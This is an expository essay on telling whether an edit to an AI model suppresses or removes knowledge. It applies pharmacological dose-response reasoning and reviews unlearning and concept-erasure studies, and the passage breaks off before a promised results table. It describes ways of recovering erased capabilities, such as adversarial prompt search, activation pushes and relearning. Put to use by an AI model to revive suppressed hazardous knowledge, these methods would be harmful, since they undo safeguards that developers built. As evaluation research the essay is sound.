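# Dose-response curves as evidence of whether a model edit suppresses or removes

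## Suppression, removal and the strength of an edit

A model edit is a change that developers make to a trained AI system so that it stops producing certain outputs, such as work in a living artist's style or instructions for making a pathogen. The edit may change the system's weights (the numbers learned in training) or its calculations as it runs. It may suppress the knowledge behind those outputs, leaving it in the model but keeping it from reaching the output, or it may remove the knowledge altogether. A dose-response curve plots a measured output against the strength of an intervention. Pharmacologists have long used these curves to study drugs, and researchers can draw them for model edits by increasing an edit's strength in steps and recording what the model still does. Whether such a curve can distinguish suppression from removal is an open question.

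Suppressing a capability and removing it can produce the same behavior. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model on English and Korean text, and another, the "oracle", on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's outputs, and did the same with a new, randomly initialized network. Both ended up matching the oracle almost perfectly in Korean as well as English, so neither appeared to know Korean. But when the researchers trained them on a little Korean text, the originally bilingual model picked up the language much faster.

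### What counts as gone

Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, separate two goals: taking the effect of training data out of a model, and keeping content out of its outputs. They argue that neither secures the other. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey of methods for language models, divide the ground into three levels:

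- Behavioural suppression: the model no longer gives the unwanted output under ordinary prompts, but its parameters may still hold the knowledge.
- Representation-level attenuation: the knowledge is weaker inside the model, and an attacker may still recover part of it.
- True forgetting: the model is equivalent, inside and out, to one that developers trained from scratch without the data.

None of the methods in the survey achieves true forgetting. Suppression in the plain sense is the top item on that list, and removal is the bottom one, or as near to it as anyone can get. Attenuation is hard to classify because the model has lost only part of what it had.

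Equivalence to a retrained model is also a hard standard to apply. Bogen and colleagues point out that a model retrained without any record of a particular phone number might still generate that number from what it has learned about phone numbers in general. There may also be no single retrained model to match. In *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning*, Yu, He and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned copies of the same language model on the same four datasets in different orders, then applied the same unlearning procedure, at the same strength, to one of the datasets. In a Llama model with one billion parameters, the average log-probability of the targeted responses fell by 7.9 when that dataset had come first in training and by only 0.18 when it had come last. A difference in training history alone can therefore make one dose-response curve steep and another shallow.

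### How the models and the edits work

Much of the work on edit strength concerns diffusion models, the usual kind of image generator. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes a forward process that gradually adds noise to a real image until only noise remains. The model learns to reverse this process. It generates an image by starting from random noise, estimating how much of the current image is noise, removing some of it and repeating, so coarse shapes appear before details.

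A text prompt goes in at every step. To make the prompt count for more, the standard trick ("classifier-free guidance") has the model estimate the noise twice, once with the prompt and once without, and then exaggerates the difference:

guided estimate = ε(x) + g · [ε(x, prompt) − ε(x)], with g greater than 1

Here x is the half-finished image and ε is the model's noise estimate. Concept erasure means changing such a model so that it no longer generates a chosen object or style. Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, did it by reversing the sign. They trained the model until its estimate for a prompt such as "Van Gogh" came close to

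ε(x) − η · [ε(x, prompt) − ε(x)]

which pushes the picture away from whatever the original model associated with the words. The number η sets how hard. In one version of the method they changed only the layers through which the text enters, and an edit there might well cut the link between a name and a style while the style itself survives. They wrote at the time that users could not circumvent the erasure even with the weights in hand, a claim that later attacks overturned. Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, have since given the two possibilities names of their own for image models: "guidance-based avoidance", where the edit steers generation elsewhere, and "destruction-based removal", where the edit makes the concept itself unlikely.

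Researchers usually judge erasure by inspecting generated images, either by eye or with a classifier. Lee, Mai and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, generate 40 images for each erased style and count how often a trained classifier fails to detect the style. This score measures only the model's output, so it would be the same whether the edit made the model avoid the style or destroyed its knowledge of it.

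Unlearning is the broader term, and the common one for language models. It means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned chosen data or knowledge. Shankar and colleagues give the typical recipe, which is to adjust the weights so as to minimise

(error on data to keep) − λ · (error on data to forget)

The subtraction rewards the model for getting the unwanted data wrong, and a larger λ increases the reward. Plain gradient ascent drops the term for the data to keep and only increases the error on the unwanted data.

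Each layer of a language model passes a long list of numbers, its activations, to the next. A steering vector changes these activations and leaves the model's weights unchanged. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) describes the common way to construct one. Researchers run the model on two contrasting sets of prompts, such as safe and malicious requests about code, average one layer's activations over each set, and subtract one average from the other. The difference v is the steering vector. While the model runs, they replace that layer's activations h with h + αv, where α is the steering coefficient.

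A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a few active features drawn from a much larger set. Many of the features correspond to something a person can name. Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression or Deletion*, used sparse autoencoders to examine twelve unlearning methods for image classifiers. They found the features that distinguish one class, measured their values in the original model, and pushed the edited model's features towards those values and well past them, with a coefficient of 10. Two of the methods, RandomLabel and EU-K, had each reduced accuracy on pictures of birds to 0%. After the push, the RandomLabel model labelled 100% of the birds correctly, while the EU-K model, in which the method had reset whole layers, stayed at 0%.

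Jang and colleagues conclude that RandomLabel suppressed the bird class and EU-K deleted it. This is plausible, but their test doesn't fully establish it. The test takes its bird signal from the original model, so a success shows that the edited model's later layers still respond to such a signal, but not that its earlier layers still compute one. The restoration scores also cover only pictures of birds, so they don't show how many pictures of frogs and trucks the same intervention would have made the model classify as birds.

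### Doses and curves

The dose is how much of an edit someone applies, and the response is the output measure plotted against it. The dose can be the number of training steps. Gandikota and colleagues ran 1,000 for each erasure. It can also be a scale inside the edit, such as η, λ or the learning rate (how far the weights move at each step). A third choice is α in a weight blend, which mixes two sets of weights in proportions (1 − α) and α. Lee, Foote and colleagues blended an unlearned model's weights with random noise, at α from 0.1 to 0.8, then trained the model to recover its wanted abilities. For steering vectors, the dose is the coefficient.

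These scales have no common unit. A thousand training steps can't be measured against a steering coefficient of 5, so a comparison between different kinds of edit has to rest on the shape of the curve. The slope is how fast the response changes with dose. A threshold is a dose below which little happens, and a plateau is a range over which extra dose makes no difference. The ceiling is the largest effect that any dose achieves, and the EC50 is the dose that gives half of that effect. Suppose an edit can cut the share of images showing a dog from 90% to 30% at most. The ceiling is a fall of 60 points, so the EC50 is the dose at which the share has fallen by 30 points, to 60%.

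*Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2026) applied gradient ascent to Yi-6B, an open language model, at four learning rates. The model's accuracy on the data to be forgotten was 78.9% before the edit. At learning rates of 3, 4, 5 and 6 millionths, it fell to 65.4%, 62.4%, 60.3% and 58.2%. Most of the drop had already occurred at the lowest dose, and each further increase lowered accuracy by only 2 to 3 points. There are no measurements between zero and the lowest dose, so we can't tell whether there is a threshold.

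Accuracy on the data that the model was supposed to keep also fell, from 65.5% to 54.0% at the lowest dose and 49.5% at the highest. An edit can stop a model from producing the target by damaging the model generally, and that may have happened here. *Between Suppression and Collapse* (2026) follows language models through the course of unlearning and finds that reproduction of the target text can fall before general quality breaks down. A curve for the target therefore needs a companion curve for everything else, or damage will be mistaken for forgetting. The target curve also can't fall below 0%, so once it reaches that point, a stronger edit could change a great deal inside the model without moving the curve.

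### Two detectors with the same curve

The following example is an illustration, with numbers chosen to make the point.

A detector multiplies its input signal by a weight of 1, subtracts 2, and fires if the result, its margin, is above 0. With a signal of 4, the margin is 2 and the detector fires. An edit of dose a, which runs from 0 to 1, can lower this margin in two ways. A removal edit shrinks the weight to (1 − a), so the margin becomes 4(1 − a) − 2. A suppression edit leaves the weight alone and subtracts an extra bias of 4a, so the margin becomes 4 − 2 − 4a. Both expressions equal 2 − 4a, so the two edits produce the same dose-response curve, and the detector stops firing at a = 0.5 in either case.

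Then double the signal to 8.

| Dose a | Margin at signal 4, either edit | Margin at signal 8, removal | Margin at signal 8, suppression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.75 | −1 | 0 | 3 |
| 1 | −2 | −2 | 2 |

At the full dose, the removed detector still does not fire, with a margin of −2, while the suppressed one does, with a margin of +2. For a signal s and dose a, the gap between the two margins is a(s − 4). At s = 4 the gap is zero at every dose, so finer steps, more repeats and better instruments would not have helped. Statisticians call this an identification problem, because no amount of such data could distinguish the two explanations. Varying the signal as well as the dose did distinguish them. Pharmacologists use the same approach when they vary two drugs at once.

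The table's removal column also shows that shrinking a weight is only attenuation until the weight reaches zero. At a = 0.75, the weight is down to a quarter of its original value, but any signal above 8 would still set off the detector.

In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) study something close to this detector in a real but tiny network. The network compresses 16 input features into four numbers, reconstructs the features, and clips any negative output to zero. They trained it to stop outputting one feature, B, while keeping the compressing half fixed. Their main measure was the probability that an input containing B gets a higher B score than an input without it, so 0.5 is chance level. Training reduced this from 0.853 to 0.504. Restoring only the original bias on the B output, a single number, brought it back to 0.820, so most of the ability had remained just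 below the clipping threshold. When they instead scaled the B output down to a seventeenth of its size, the measure stayed at 0.853, because a smaller output still ranks the inputs in the same order.

When the squeezing half could learn too, B became faint and fragile but was still there. Its contribution to the four numbers shrank from 0.2 to 0.0023, and restoring the bias did not recover it (0.501). A simple linear probe, a separate predictor that looks for B in the four numbers, scored 0.511, little better than chance. Those results alone would suggest removal, but a more flexible probe still scored 0.722, which fell to 0.502 when the researchers added a little noise. Samanta and colleagues also tried a patch that flipped negative scores to positive. It made the B output larger but scored 0.159, far worse than guessing, because the patched output responded most to inputs without B. A test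 of recovery therefore needs to include inputs without the target, since a larger output could otherwise pass for recovery.

In a language model, the second quantity can be the wording of the prompt. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports a sweep over unlearning steps in which researchers asked the model questions such as the full name of an author born in Kuwait City. When the prompt included the opening words of the answer, the model gave the correct name about 90% of the time, and the rate stayed high across all the unlearning steps. The rate was consistently lower when the prompt contained only the question.

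 The knowledge was there at every dose, and the missing piece was mostly the form of the answer.

Two questions apply to any sweep of an edit's strength. Does the shape of the curve differ between suppression and removal, or would both have produced it? And does a test that doesn't use the curve support the mechanism inferred from it? A difference in shape is not enough on its own, because training history and damage to the model can also bend a curve.

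## How pharmacologists infer a drug's action from dose-response curves

Pharmacologists have long faced a version of this problem. Many drugs act on receptors, the proteins that cells use to detect chemical signals. An agonist binds to a receptor and activates it. An antagonist binds without activating it and so blocks the agonist. A competitive antagonist repeatedly binds and detaches, so the receptors stay usable and enough agonist can overcome the block. An irreversible antagonist stays bound, and the cell loses the use of that receptor. At a single dose of agonist, either antagonist can reduce the response by the same amount. The methods for distinguishing them are relevant here because competitive antagonism resembles suppression and irreversible antagonism resembles removal.

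### The Hill equation

The standard formula for a dose-response curve is the Hill equation:

E = E₀ + (Emax − E₀) · [A]ⁿ / (EC50ⁿ + [A]ⁿ)

[A] is the concentration of the drug and E is the response. E₀ is the response without any drug, and Emax is the response that the curve approaches at very high doses. At [A] = EC50, the response is halfway between E₀ and Emax. The exponent n, called the Hill slope, sets the steepness of the curve. Going from 10% to 90% of the full effect takes an 81-fold increase in dose when n = 1, a ninefold increase when n = 2, and a threefold increase when n = 4.

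A more potent drug needs a smaller dose to produce a given effect, so it has a lower EC50. Efficacy is the drug's maximum effect, though pharmacologists also use the word for how strongly a drug activates each receptor it binds to. The more potent of two drugs can have the smaller maximum effect. Harris, Frick and colleagues (2016), in *An unbiased metric of antiproliferative drug effect in vitro*, treated breast cancer cells with two drugs that interfere with metabolism. Rotenone had an EC50 of about 8.5 nanomolar and phenformin one of about 25 micromolar, so rotenone was roughly 3,000 times as potent. But at saturating doses, the cells on rotenone still multiplied slowly, while the population on phenformin shrank. Similarly, a model edit that works at a low strength does not necessarily have the largest maximum effect.

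The value of n alone does not identify a mechanism. Archibald Hill introduced the equation in 1910 to describe how oxygen binds to haemoglobin, and did not derive it from any mechanism of binding. According to SBFTE's *Hill Coefficient and the Concentration Effect Relationship* (2026), a glossary from the Brazilian pharmacology society, people sometimes wrongly connect n with the number of binding sites on a receptor. In *The Hill equation revisited*, Weiss (1997) accepts n as the number of binding sites only under marked positive cooperativity, where binding at one site makes binding at the others much easier.

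A dose-response curve can be steep even when the sites don't cooperate. *The Relation Between Classical and Cooperative Models for Drug Action* (Colquhoun, 1973) works through an ion channel made of four subunits that change shape independently. The channel opens only when all four are in the right shape. The resulting curve has a Hill slope of up to 1.8, which is also a poor estimate of the number of subunits. Something similar could happen with an edited image model if a classifier labels a picture "dog" only when several features are present together. The share of its pictures labeled "dog" could then fall steeply with edit strength even if each feature faded gradually, whether the edit hid the features or destroyed them.

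Sta, Adamer and Molina-Paris (2022) point out in *Algebraic study of receptor-ligand systems* that fitting a dose-response curve gives its EC50 and height but no insight into mechanism. Understanding the mechanism requires a model of what happens at the receptor.

### How competition and destruction should look

Alfred Clark, who put receptor theory on a quantitative footing in the 1920s, assumed that the response was proportional to the fraction of receptors that the agonist occupied. Scott, in *A Pharmacological Study of Compounds Related to Acetylcholine*, an Edinburgh thesis from the 1960s, notes that Clark himself doubted this might always hold. In 1937, John Gaddum extended the theory to an agonist A and an antagonist B that compete for the same receptors:

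fraction occupied by A = ([A]/K_A) / (1 + [A]/K_A + [B]/K_B)

K_A is the concentration at which the agonist, on its own, would occupy half of the receptors, and K_B is the same for the antagonist. A low K means tight binding. Rearranging the equation shows that the antagonist multiplies the agonist's EC50 by (1 + [B]/K_B). The antagonist doesn't change the ceiling, because a large enough [A] makes the other terms negligible.

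If K_A = K_B = 1 and the antagonist concentration is 9, the EC50 rises from 1 to 10, so every response requires ten times as much agonist. The maximum is still 100%.

The factor by which the antagonist raises the required dose is the dose ratio, r. Gaddum's equation gives r − 1 = [B]/K_B, or in logarithms

log(r − 1) = log[B] − log K_B

Heinz Schild turned this into a test. The experimenter measures an agonist curve at each of several antagonist concentrations and plots log(r − 1) against log[B]. If the two drugs compete, the plot should be a straight line with a slope of 1 that crosses zero where [B] = K_B. With K_B = 1, antagonist concentrations of 1, 9 and 99 should give dose ratios of 2, 10 and 100. Colquhoun reports that most experiments follow the predicted line very accurately. A good fit doesn't prove that the two drugs bind at the same site, because some drugs that bind elsewhere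 on the receptor give the same pattern over a limited range.

An irreversible antagonist should instead lower the curve's ceiling. If it leaves a fraction q of the receptors working, the response under Clark's assumption becomes q · [A]/([A] + K_A). With a tenth of the receptors left, the ceiling drops to 10% and the EC50 stays at 1. The classical rule is therefore that a shift to the right means competition and a lower ceiling means lost receptors.

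### Spare receptors

The classical rule failed in experiments on guinea-pig intestine that Mark Nickerson reported in 1956, as Scott recounts. Nickerson applied GD-121, an irreversible antagonist, to the tissue for five minutes, then tested its response to histamine, which makes the muscle contract. As he raised the concentration of GD-121, the histamine curve moved right by two log units, a factor of 100, with no significant change in its shape or maximum. The rule would classify this as competition, even though GD-121 is irreversible. It took further treatment to produce a block that no amount of histamine could overcome.

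R. P. Stephenson offered an explanation in the same year. He dropped the assumption that response is proportional to occupancy, and proposed that a strong agonist could produce a full response while occupying only a small fraction of a tissue's receptors. He defined the stimulus as the fraction of receptors occupied multiplied by a number for how strongly the drug activates a receptor, and assumed only that equal stimuli produce equal responses. He could then compare drugs without knowing how the tissue converts stimulus into response. In one of his tests, which Colquhoun describes, the experimenter finds the dose of a strong agonist that produces a certain effect alone, and then the dose that produces the same effect alongside a weaker agonist. The weaker drug stimulates the tissue but also occupies receptors that the stronger one would have activated more strongly. Comparing the two doses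 lets the experimenter estimate how tightly the weaker drug binds.

Pharmacologists came to call the receptors beyond those needed for a full response spare receptors, or the receptor reserve. Buchwald (2025), in *Quantification of signal amplification for receptors*, objects to the word "spare" because no separate pool of receptors sits idle. The cell amplifies the signal after the receptor, so a few active receptors are enough for a full response.

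The operational model gives this idea a simple form. Black and Leff (1983), in *Operational Models of Pharmacological Agonism*, began from the observation that measured agonist curves are commonly hyperbolic, the shape that the Hill equation has when n = 1. They deduced that if binding follows the ordinary law of mass action, then the step from occupancy to effect must be hyperbolic too. In the version with slope 1, the response as a fraction of the most the tissue can do is

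E = τ[A] / (K_A + (1 + τ)[A])

The number τ is the total quantity of receptors divided by the quantity of occupied receptors that gives a half-maximal effect. The curve's ceiling is τ/(1 + τ) and its EC50 is K_A/(1 + τ). An irreversible antagonist that destroys 90% of the receptors divides τ by ten and leaves K_A unchanged. The following figures come from the formula, starting from K_A = 1 and τ = 100.

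| Receptors left | τ | Ceiling | EC50 | Rise in EC50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 99% | 0.0099 | – |
| 50% | 50 | 98% | 0.020 | 2-fold |
| 10% | 10 | 91% | 0.091 | 9-fold |
| 1% | 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 50-fold |
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 9% | 0.91 | 92-fold |

Destroying nine tenths of the receptors shifts the curve about ninefold to the right and lowers its maximum from 99% to 91%, a drop that ordinary variation between strips of tissue could easily hide. A competitive antagonist at about eight times its K_B would produce the same shift and leave the maximum at 99%, so an experimenter who stopped at this point would probably mistake removal for competition. The difference becomes plain only further down the table. Destruction can raise the EC50 by at most a factor of 1 + τ, here 101, and the maximum falls towards zero as the EC50 approaches that limit, whereas a competitive antagonist can keep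 shifting the curve indefinitely.

Nickerson's result implies an even larger reserve. For the EC50 to rise a hundredfold with the maximum response still at 95%, τ has to start at about 2,000 and about 99% of the receptors have to be disabled. *A Receptor Model With Binding Affinity, Activation Efficacy, and Signal Amplification Parameters* (Buchwald, 2019) cites consistent work in which histamine produced a nearly full response in guinea-pig intestine while occupying about 2% of the receptors.

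### When competition lowers the ceiling

The opposite mistake, taking occupied receptors for destroyed ones, is also possible. Gaddum's equation assumes that both drugs have reached equilibrium, but experimenters often soak the tissue in the antagonist, add the agonist and read the response within minutes. If the antagonist takes hours to dissociate, the receptors it occupies are unavailable for the whole measurement, even though they are intact.

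The operational model shows how large the error can be. At a concentration of 9 with K_B = 1, the antagonist occupies 90% of the receptors before the agonist is added. In a tissue with little reserve (τ = 1, K_A = 1), a fast competitive antagonist would move the EC50 from 0.5 to 5 and leave the maximum response at 50%. A very slow one would act as if it had destroyed 90% of the receptors, lowering the effective τ to 0.1 and the maximum response to 9%.

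After the experimenter washes the free antagonist out of the tissue, a fast competitive drug leaves the receptors quickly and the response returns. A slow competitive drug takes hours to leave. After an irreversible drug, the response stays reduced until the cells make new receptors. The experimenter needs to measure the response repeatedly after the wash, because a single early measurement would not distinguish the slow drug from the irreversible one.

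The timing of a measurement can make a dose-response curve misleading even without an antagonist. Harris and colleagues gave erlotinib, a cancer drug, to three cell lines, each grown from a single lung cancer cell. After 72 hours the three populations were nearly the same size at every concentration, so their standard dose-response curves were essentially identical. After that, two of the populations shrank and the third kept growing slowly.

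The inferred action can also depend on which response is measured. *The action of acetylcholine and other drugs* describes two responses in the same guinea-pig intestinal muscle, its contraction and the outflow of ions from its cells. Dibenamine, an irreversible antagonist, shifted the contraction curve to the right in parallel but lowered the outflow curve without shifting it. By the classical rule, dibenamine was competitive for contraction and non-competitive for ion outflow.

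The researchers estimated the reserve with another irreversible antagonist, benzilylcholine mustard, and found that it was similar for the two responses. They concluded that the muscle probably had two types of receptor. The curves alone would have supported the wrong explanation, a difference in reserve, because acetylcholine needed a thousand times the concentration to cause outflow as to cause contraction.

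Amplification can also hide a drug's low maximum effect. Buchwald compares two responses to drugs acting on the M3 muscarinic receptor: an early one, in which the signalling molecule GTP attaches to a protein next to the receptor, and a later one, a rise in calcium inside the cell. For a full agonist, the early response had an EC50 only 1.6 times lower than the concentration that occupies half the receptors, while the calcium response had an EC50 about 14,000 times lower. Methacholine reached only 66% of the maximum at the early step but produced a full calcium response, so measuring calcium alone would not have shown that it was weaker.

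### Reading a family of curves

An agonist curve alone cannot reliably separate how tightly the agonist binds from how large the tissue's reserve is. Suppose one tissue has K_A = 1 and τ = 100, while in another the agonist binds ten times more weakly (K_A = 10) but the reserve is ten times larger (τ = 1,000). The formulas give an EC50 of 0.0099 in the first and 0.0100 in the second, with ceilings of 99.0% and 99.9%. No realistic experiment would distinguish the two curves. Buchwald cites a mathematical analysis which concludes that, in general, response data alone give a precise estimate of the ratio τ/K_A but not of τ.

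Destroying 99% of the receptors in both tissues lowers the first tissue's maximum response to 50%, but the second's only to 91%. This second dose separates two explanations that the first dose could not, much as doubling the signal separated the two detectors earlier.

Robert Furchgott built a method on this in 1966. The experimenter records the agonist curve, destroys some of the receptors with an irreversible antagonist, and records the curve again. Then they find pairs of doses that give the same response, [A] before the treatment and [A′] after it. Whatever the cell does with the signal, equal responses should mean equal numbers of occupied receptors. If a fraction q of the receptors survived, then

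[A]/([A] + K_A) = q · [A′]/([A′] + K_A)

and rearranging gives

1/[A] = (1/q) · 1/[A′] + (1 − q)/(q · K_A)

A plot of 1/[A] against 1/[A′] should therefore be a straight line. Its slope gives q and its intercept then gives K_A, with no need to know how the tissue amplifies the signal. Colquhoun reports that experiments usually produce a straight line, and that the estimates agree quite well with those from other methods.

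Buchwald reanalyses data of this kind from rabbit heart tissue. The original experimenters measured the curve of the agonist oxotremorine-M, which reduces the activity of an enzyme in the heart muscle, in untreated tissue and after two strengths of treatment with benzilylcholine mustard. Before treatment, the EC50 was 10 times lower than the concentration needed to occupy half of the receptors. After the two treatments it was 3.5 and 1.8 times lower, as expected from a shrinking reserve. The three curves together gave a half-occupancy concentration of about 4.5 micromolar, in good agreement with the 4.0 from an independent, direct binding test. The fraction of surviving receptors was less certain. For the milder treatment, one way of fitting the curves gave 29% and another gave 41%, though both gave 6% for the stronger treatment.

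Experiments that compare equal responses ignore what happens after the receptor, so they can measure how tightly a drug binds without settling what the receptor does next. Colquhoun shows that, in most such experiments, a large class of models in which receptors switch between two shapes predicts the same results as the classical theory. The antagonist may also act somewhere other than the receptor. A functional antagonist opposes the agonist's effect through another route, and according to the glossary *In vitro pharmacology*, its effects can closely mimic those of a drug acting at the receptor.

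### Elicitation effort as the agonist

For an edited model, the edit corresponds to the antagonist, and elicitation effort, meaning how hard someone tries to get the unwanted output back, corresponds to the agonist. They can increase this effort by trying more prompts, running an automated prompt search for more steps, or pushing the model's activations harder towards the target. Varying edit strength at one fixed prompt is like raising the antagonist dose while holding the agonist at a single dose, which can't distinguish a competitive antagonist from an irreversible one.

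A pharmacological design would vary both edit strength and elicitation effort. At each strength, researchers would increase the effort until the response stopped rising, then record that ceiling and the effort needed to get halfway to it. If the edit suppresses the knowledge, making it stronger should increase the effort needed without lowering the ceiling, whereas if it removes the knowledge, the ceiling should fall. The sweep in *Rethinking Benign Relearning* uses this design on a small scale, but its two kinds of prompt are too few to locate a ceiling.

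Spare receptors suggest how this inference could fail for a model edit. A fact may be stored in several places in the model, or a weak representation of a concept may be enough for later layers to produce it. An edit could then destroy most of what was there and still show a rightward shift with an intact ceiling. Pharmacologists addressed this problem by raising the antagonist's dose until the ceiling fell. The same approach would apply here, with progressively stronger edits and a companion curve to detect general damage, which is the equivalent of functional antagonism.

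A lower maximum response could equally come from weak elicitation. If none of the prompts researchers try recover the hidden knowledge, suppression will look like removal, just as a competitive antagonist that dissociates slowly from its receptor looks irreversible.

The analogy is imperfect because elicitation can supply the missing knowledge, whereas an agonist can't build a receptor. Giving the model the opening words of an answer reveals part of it, and further training on the target text may teach the material again. Researchers therefore need to apply the same amount of elicitation to a model that never learned the material, such as the English-only oracle that Lee, Foote and colleagues trained, and count only the difference in performance between the two models.

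Prompts and weights also have no equivalent of the law of mass action. The parallel shift and the Schild slope of 1 follow from two drugs competing for identical sites at equilibrium, and no comparable theory predicts how a hundred search steps trade off against an edit's strength. Researchers can measure shifts in EC50 in a language model, but a Schild slope of 1 would have no established meaning there. The effort scale is arbitrary too. Researchers could count prompts, search steps or computing time, and each choice would stretch the curve differently and change its slope. The ceiling is more robust, because stretching the horizontal axis doesn't change a curve's height.

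Washout is the test that applies least well to model edits. Rinsing a tissue removes the free drug but doesn't repair receptors, so recovery is evidence that the receptors survived. Subtracting an edit from a model's weights restores the original model exactly, even if the edit had erased the knowledge, so recovery doesn't show whether the knowledge survived the edit. The same is true of switching off a steering vector. An equivalent test would have to remove the block without also restoring the knowledge. Samanta and colleagues came close when they restored one bias in their small network, since a single number could unblock the feature but could hardly contain it.

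## Image concepts traced as erasure gets stronger

Lu and colleagues, who proposed the terms "guidance-based avoidance" and "destruction-based removal", argue that a dose-response curve can help distinguish the two. They erased concepts from Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open image generator, and tracked what the model generated instead as the edit became stronger. Under two erasure methods, the images moved away from the original concept at a roughly steady rate. Under two others, they moved quickly at first and then levelled off. Lu and colleagues associate the steady movement with destruction and the levelling off with avoidance. The first two methods also make the concept harder to recover, which supports this reading. But the way each method trains the model may be enough to explain the shapes of the curves.

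### Avoidance and destruction

In classifier-free guidance, the model's estimate without a prompt reflects how likely different images are in general, and the prompt's pull is the change it makes to that estimate. An avoidance edit changes the pull so that the word "church" no longer leads to churches, but the model can still generate them. A destruction edit makes churches unlikely under any prompt. The word may still pull in its old direction, but the model then generates a similar image that is still likely, perhaps of another kind of building.

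The definition of destruction became stricter between versions of the paper. In the May 2025 preprint, it meant reducing the likelihood of generating the concept, which an avoidance edit also does whenever the prompt names the concept. In the abstract of the final version, published at NeurIPS later that year, Lu and colleagues refer to the "unconditional likelihood", meaning the likelihood without a prompt, and add that the edit may remove the concept entirely. Reducing this likelihood is still weaker than removal, since a model could generate churches less often without losing the ability to generate them. The tracing experiment can't measure the unconditional likelihood directly, because every image in it comes from a prompt that names the concept.

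### How the seven methods work

Lu and colleagues tested seven methods on 13 concepts: ten objects, such as a church and a golf ball, and three artists' styles.

- Gradient ascent increases the model's error on the target, as it does in language models. Here the target was 500 images per concept, and training ran for 60 steps, or only 10 for two of the concepts.
- The task vector method first trains a copy of the model to be better at the concept. The resulting change in the weights is the task vector, and the method subtracts a multiple of it: new weights = original weights − α · (copy's weights − original weights). Here α was 1.75.
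- ESD-x is the version of Gandikota and colleagues' method that trains only the cross-attention layers, through which the text enters. It moves the model's estimate for the concept's name towards the reversed-guidance target described earlier.
- ESD-u uses the same target but trains weights in the U-Net, the network that does the denoising. Both versions ran for 200 steps.
- UCE calculates new cross-attention weights from a formula. The formula replaces the target concept while trying to keep other concepts where they were.
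- RECE also uses a formula, but applies it repeatedly. After each edit, it looks for inputs that would still produce the concept and edits those too.
- STEREO searches for adversarial prompts that bring the concept back, then fine-tunes the model to withstand them.

ESD-x, UCE and RECE all edit the connection between text and image, so they plausibly work by avoidance. Gradient ascent and task vectors can change much more of the network.

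### The tracing experiment

To trace how an image changes, Lu and colleagues measured the difference between images using CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on pictures paired with captions. CLIP converts an image or a piece of text into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and a picture and a fitting caption get similar embeddings. Two pictures of churches usually have more similar embeddings than a picture of a church and a picture of a fish.

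At each edit strength, the researchers prompted the model with the concept's name, generated 25 images per concept and averaged their embeddings. The response was the straight-line distance between this average and the average for the unedited model:

response at dose d = ‖ average embedding at dose d − average embedding at dose 0 ‖

They drew this curve for four of the seven methods. For gradient ascent and task vectors, the distance grew roughly in proportion to the edit's strength. For ESD-x and ESD-u, it grew sublinearly, so each further increase in strength added less distance than the one before.

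Their explanation is that a destructive edit pushes the images further from the original concept as it gets stronger. An avoidance edit disconnects the prompt, so the model generates roughly what it would have generated without a prompt. Strengthening the edit after that makes little difference.

A curve of average distance can't, on its own, distinguish a growing share of fully changed images from a gradual change in all of them. If half of the images still show a church halfway through an edit and the other half show the eventual replacement, their average lies midway between the two. It would lie in the same place if every image had changed halfway.

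*Where Do Erased Concepts Go in Diffusion Models?*, an earlier workshop paper on the same experiment by Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, also plots how widely the images spread around their average. If a fraction f of the images had jumped a distance D and the rest had stayed put, the mean distance from the average would be 2f(1 − f)D, which peaks at D/2 when half the images have jumped. Under gradient ascent the images stayed close together throughout, so they seem to have changed together. Under ESD-x and ESD-u the spread grew as the edit became stronger. Under task vectors the images spread somewhat, but less than under ESD.

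Lu and colleagues proposed the idea of a "memory sink" after seeing the tight cluster under gradient ascent. A memory sink is a replacement that the edited model keeps producing. After they erased the English springer spaniel, the model repeatedly produced one particular kind of dog. To check whether the original model could already produce such replacements, they searched for an input that would reproduce them in that model. For three of the four replacements tested, the original model's images clustered more tightly around the replacement than the edited model's did. For the spaniel's replacement, the average distance was 2.58 in the original model and 6.81 in the edited one. The original model could therefore already produce these images, and the edit had made one of them the usual output for the concept's name.

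Memory sinks explain the consistent replacements better than they explain the straight line. If every image ended up in the same fixed sink, the distance should stop growing once the images reached it. A curve that is still rising at the highest dose suggests that the images had not yet reached the sink, or that the sink was moving.

Consistent replacements aren't a reliable sign of destruction either. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the tracing test can fail because an avoidance method can also produce them. For example, an edit that redirected "church" to "barn" would give a tight cluster of barns while leaving the church concept intact.

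### Linear, sublinear and abrupt

In the workshop paper and the May 2025 preprint, Lu and colleagues describe the curves by contrasting a "more linear" path with a "sublinear" one. On the project page for the later NeurIPS version, they instead write that gradient ascent and task vectors degrade a concept "continuously", while the ESD methods produce "more abrupt transitions".

A dose-response curve can be abrupt without being sublinear. A sublinear curve rises fastest at the lowest doses, but an abrupt one can jump at any dose. In some experiments that blend two sets of weights, for example, the curve stays flat until a late threshold and then jumps.

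The two descriptions also rest on different evidence. The earlier one summarises measured distances across images, and the later one accompanies a grid of pictures in which Van Gogh's style fades as the edit gets stronger. A viewer could see the style vanish suddenly even if the brushwork and the colours each faded gradually, just as the classifier needs several features before it labels a picture "dog". The distance measurements are better evidence of the curve's shape, and they support "sublinear" rather than "abrupt".

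### Agreement with the other probes

Lu and colleagues also tried to recover the erased concepts in several ways that don't involve the curves. Textual inversion searches for an input that produces the concept. The noise probe adds randomness while the model generates an image. In diffusion completion, the edited model finishes an image that the original model started, and in inpainting it fills a hole in a picture of the concept. The table gives the percentage of images in which a classifier recognised the erased concept, except in the last column, which gives accuracy on concepts the edit was supposed to leave alone.

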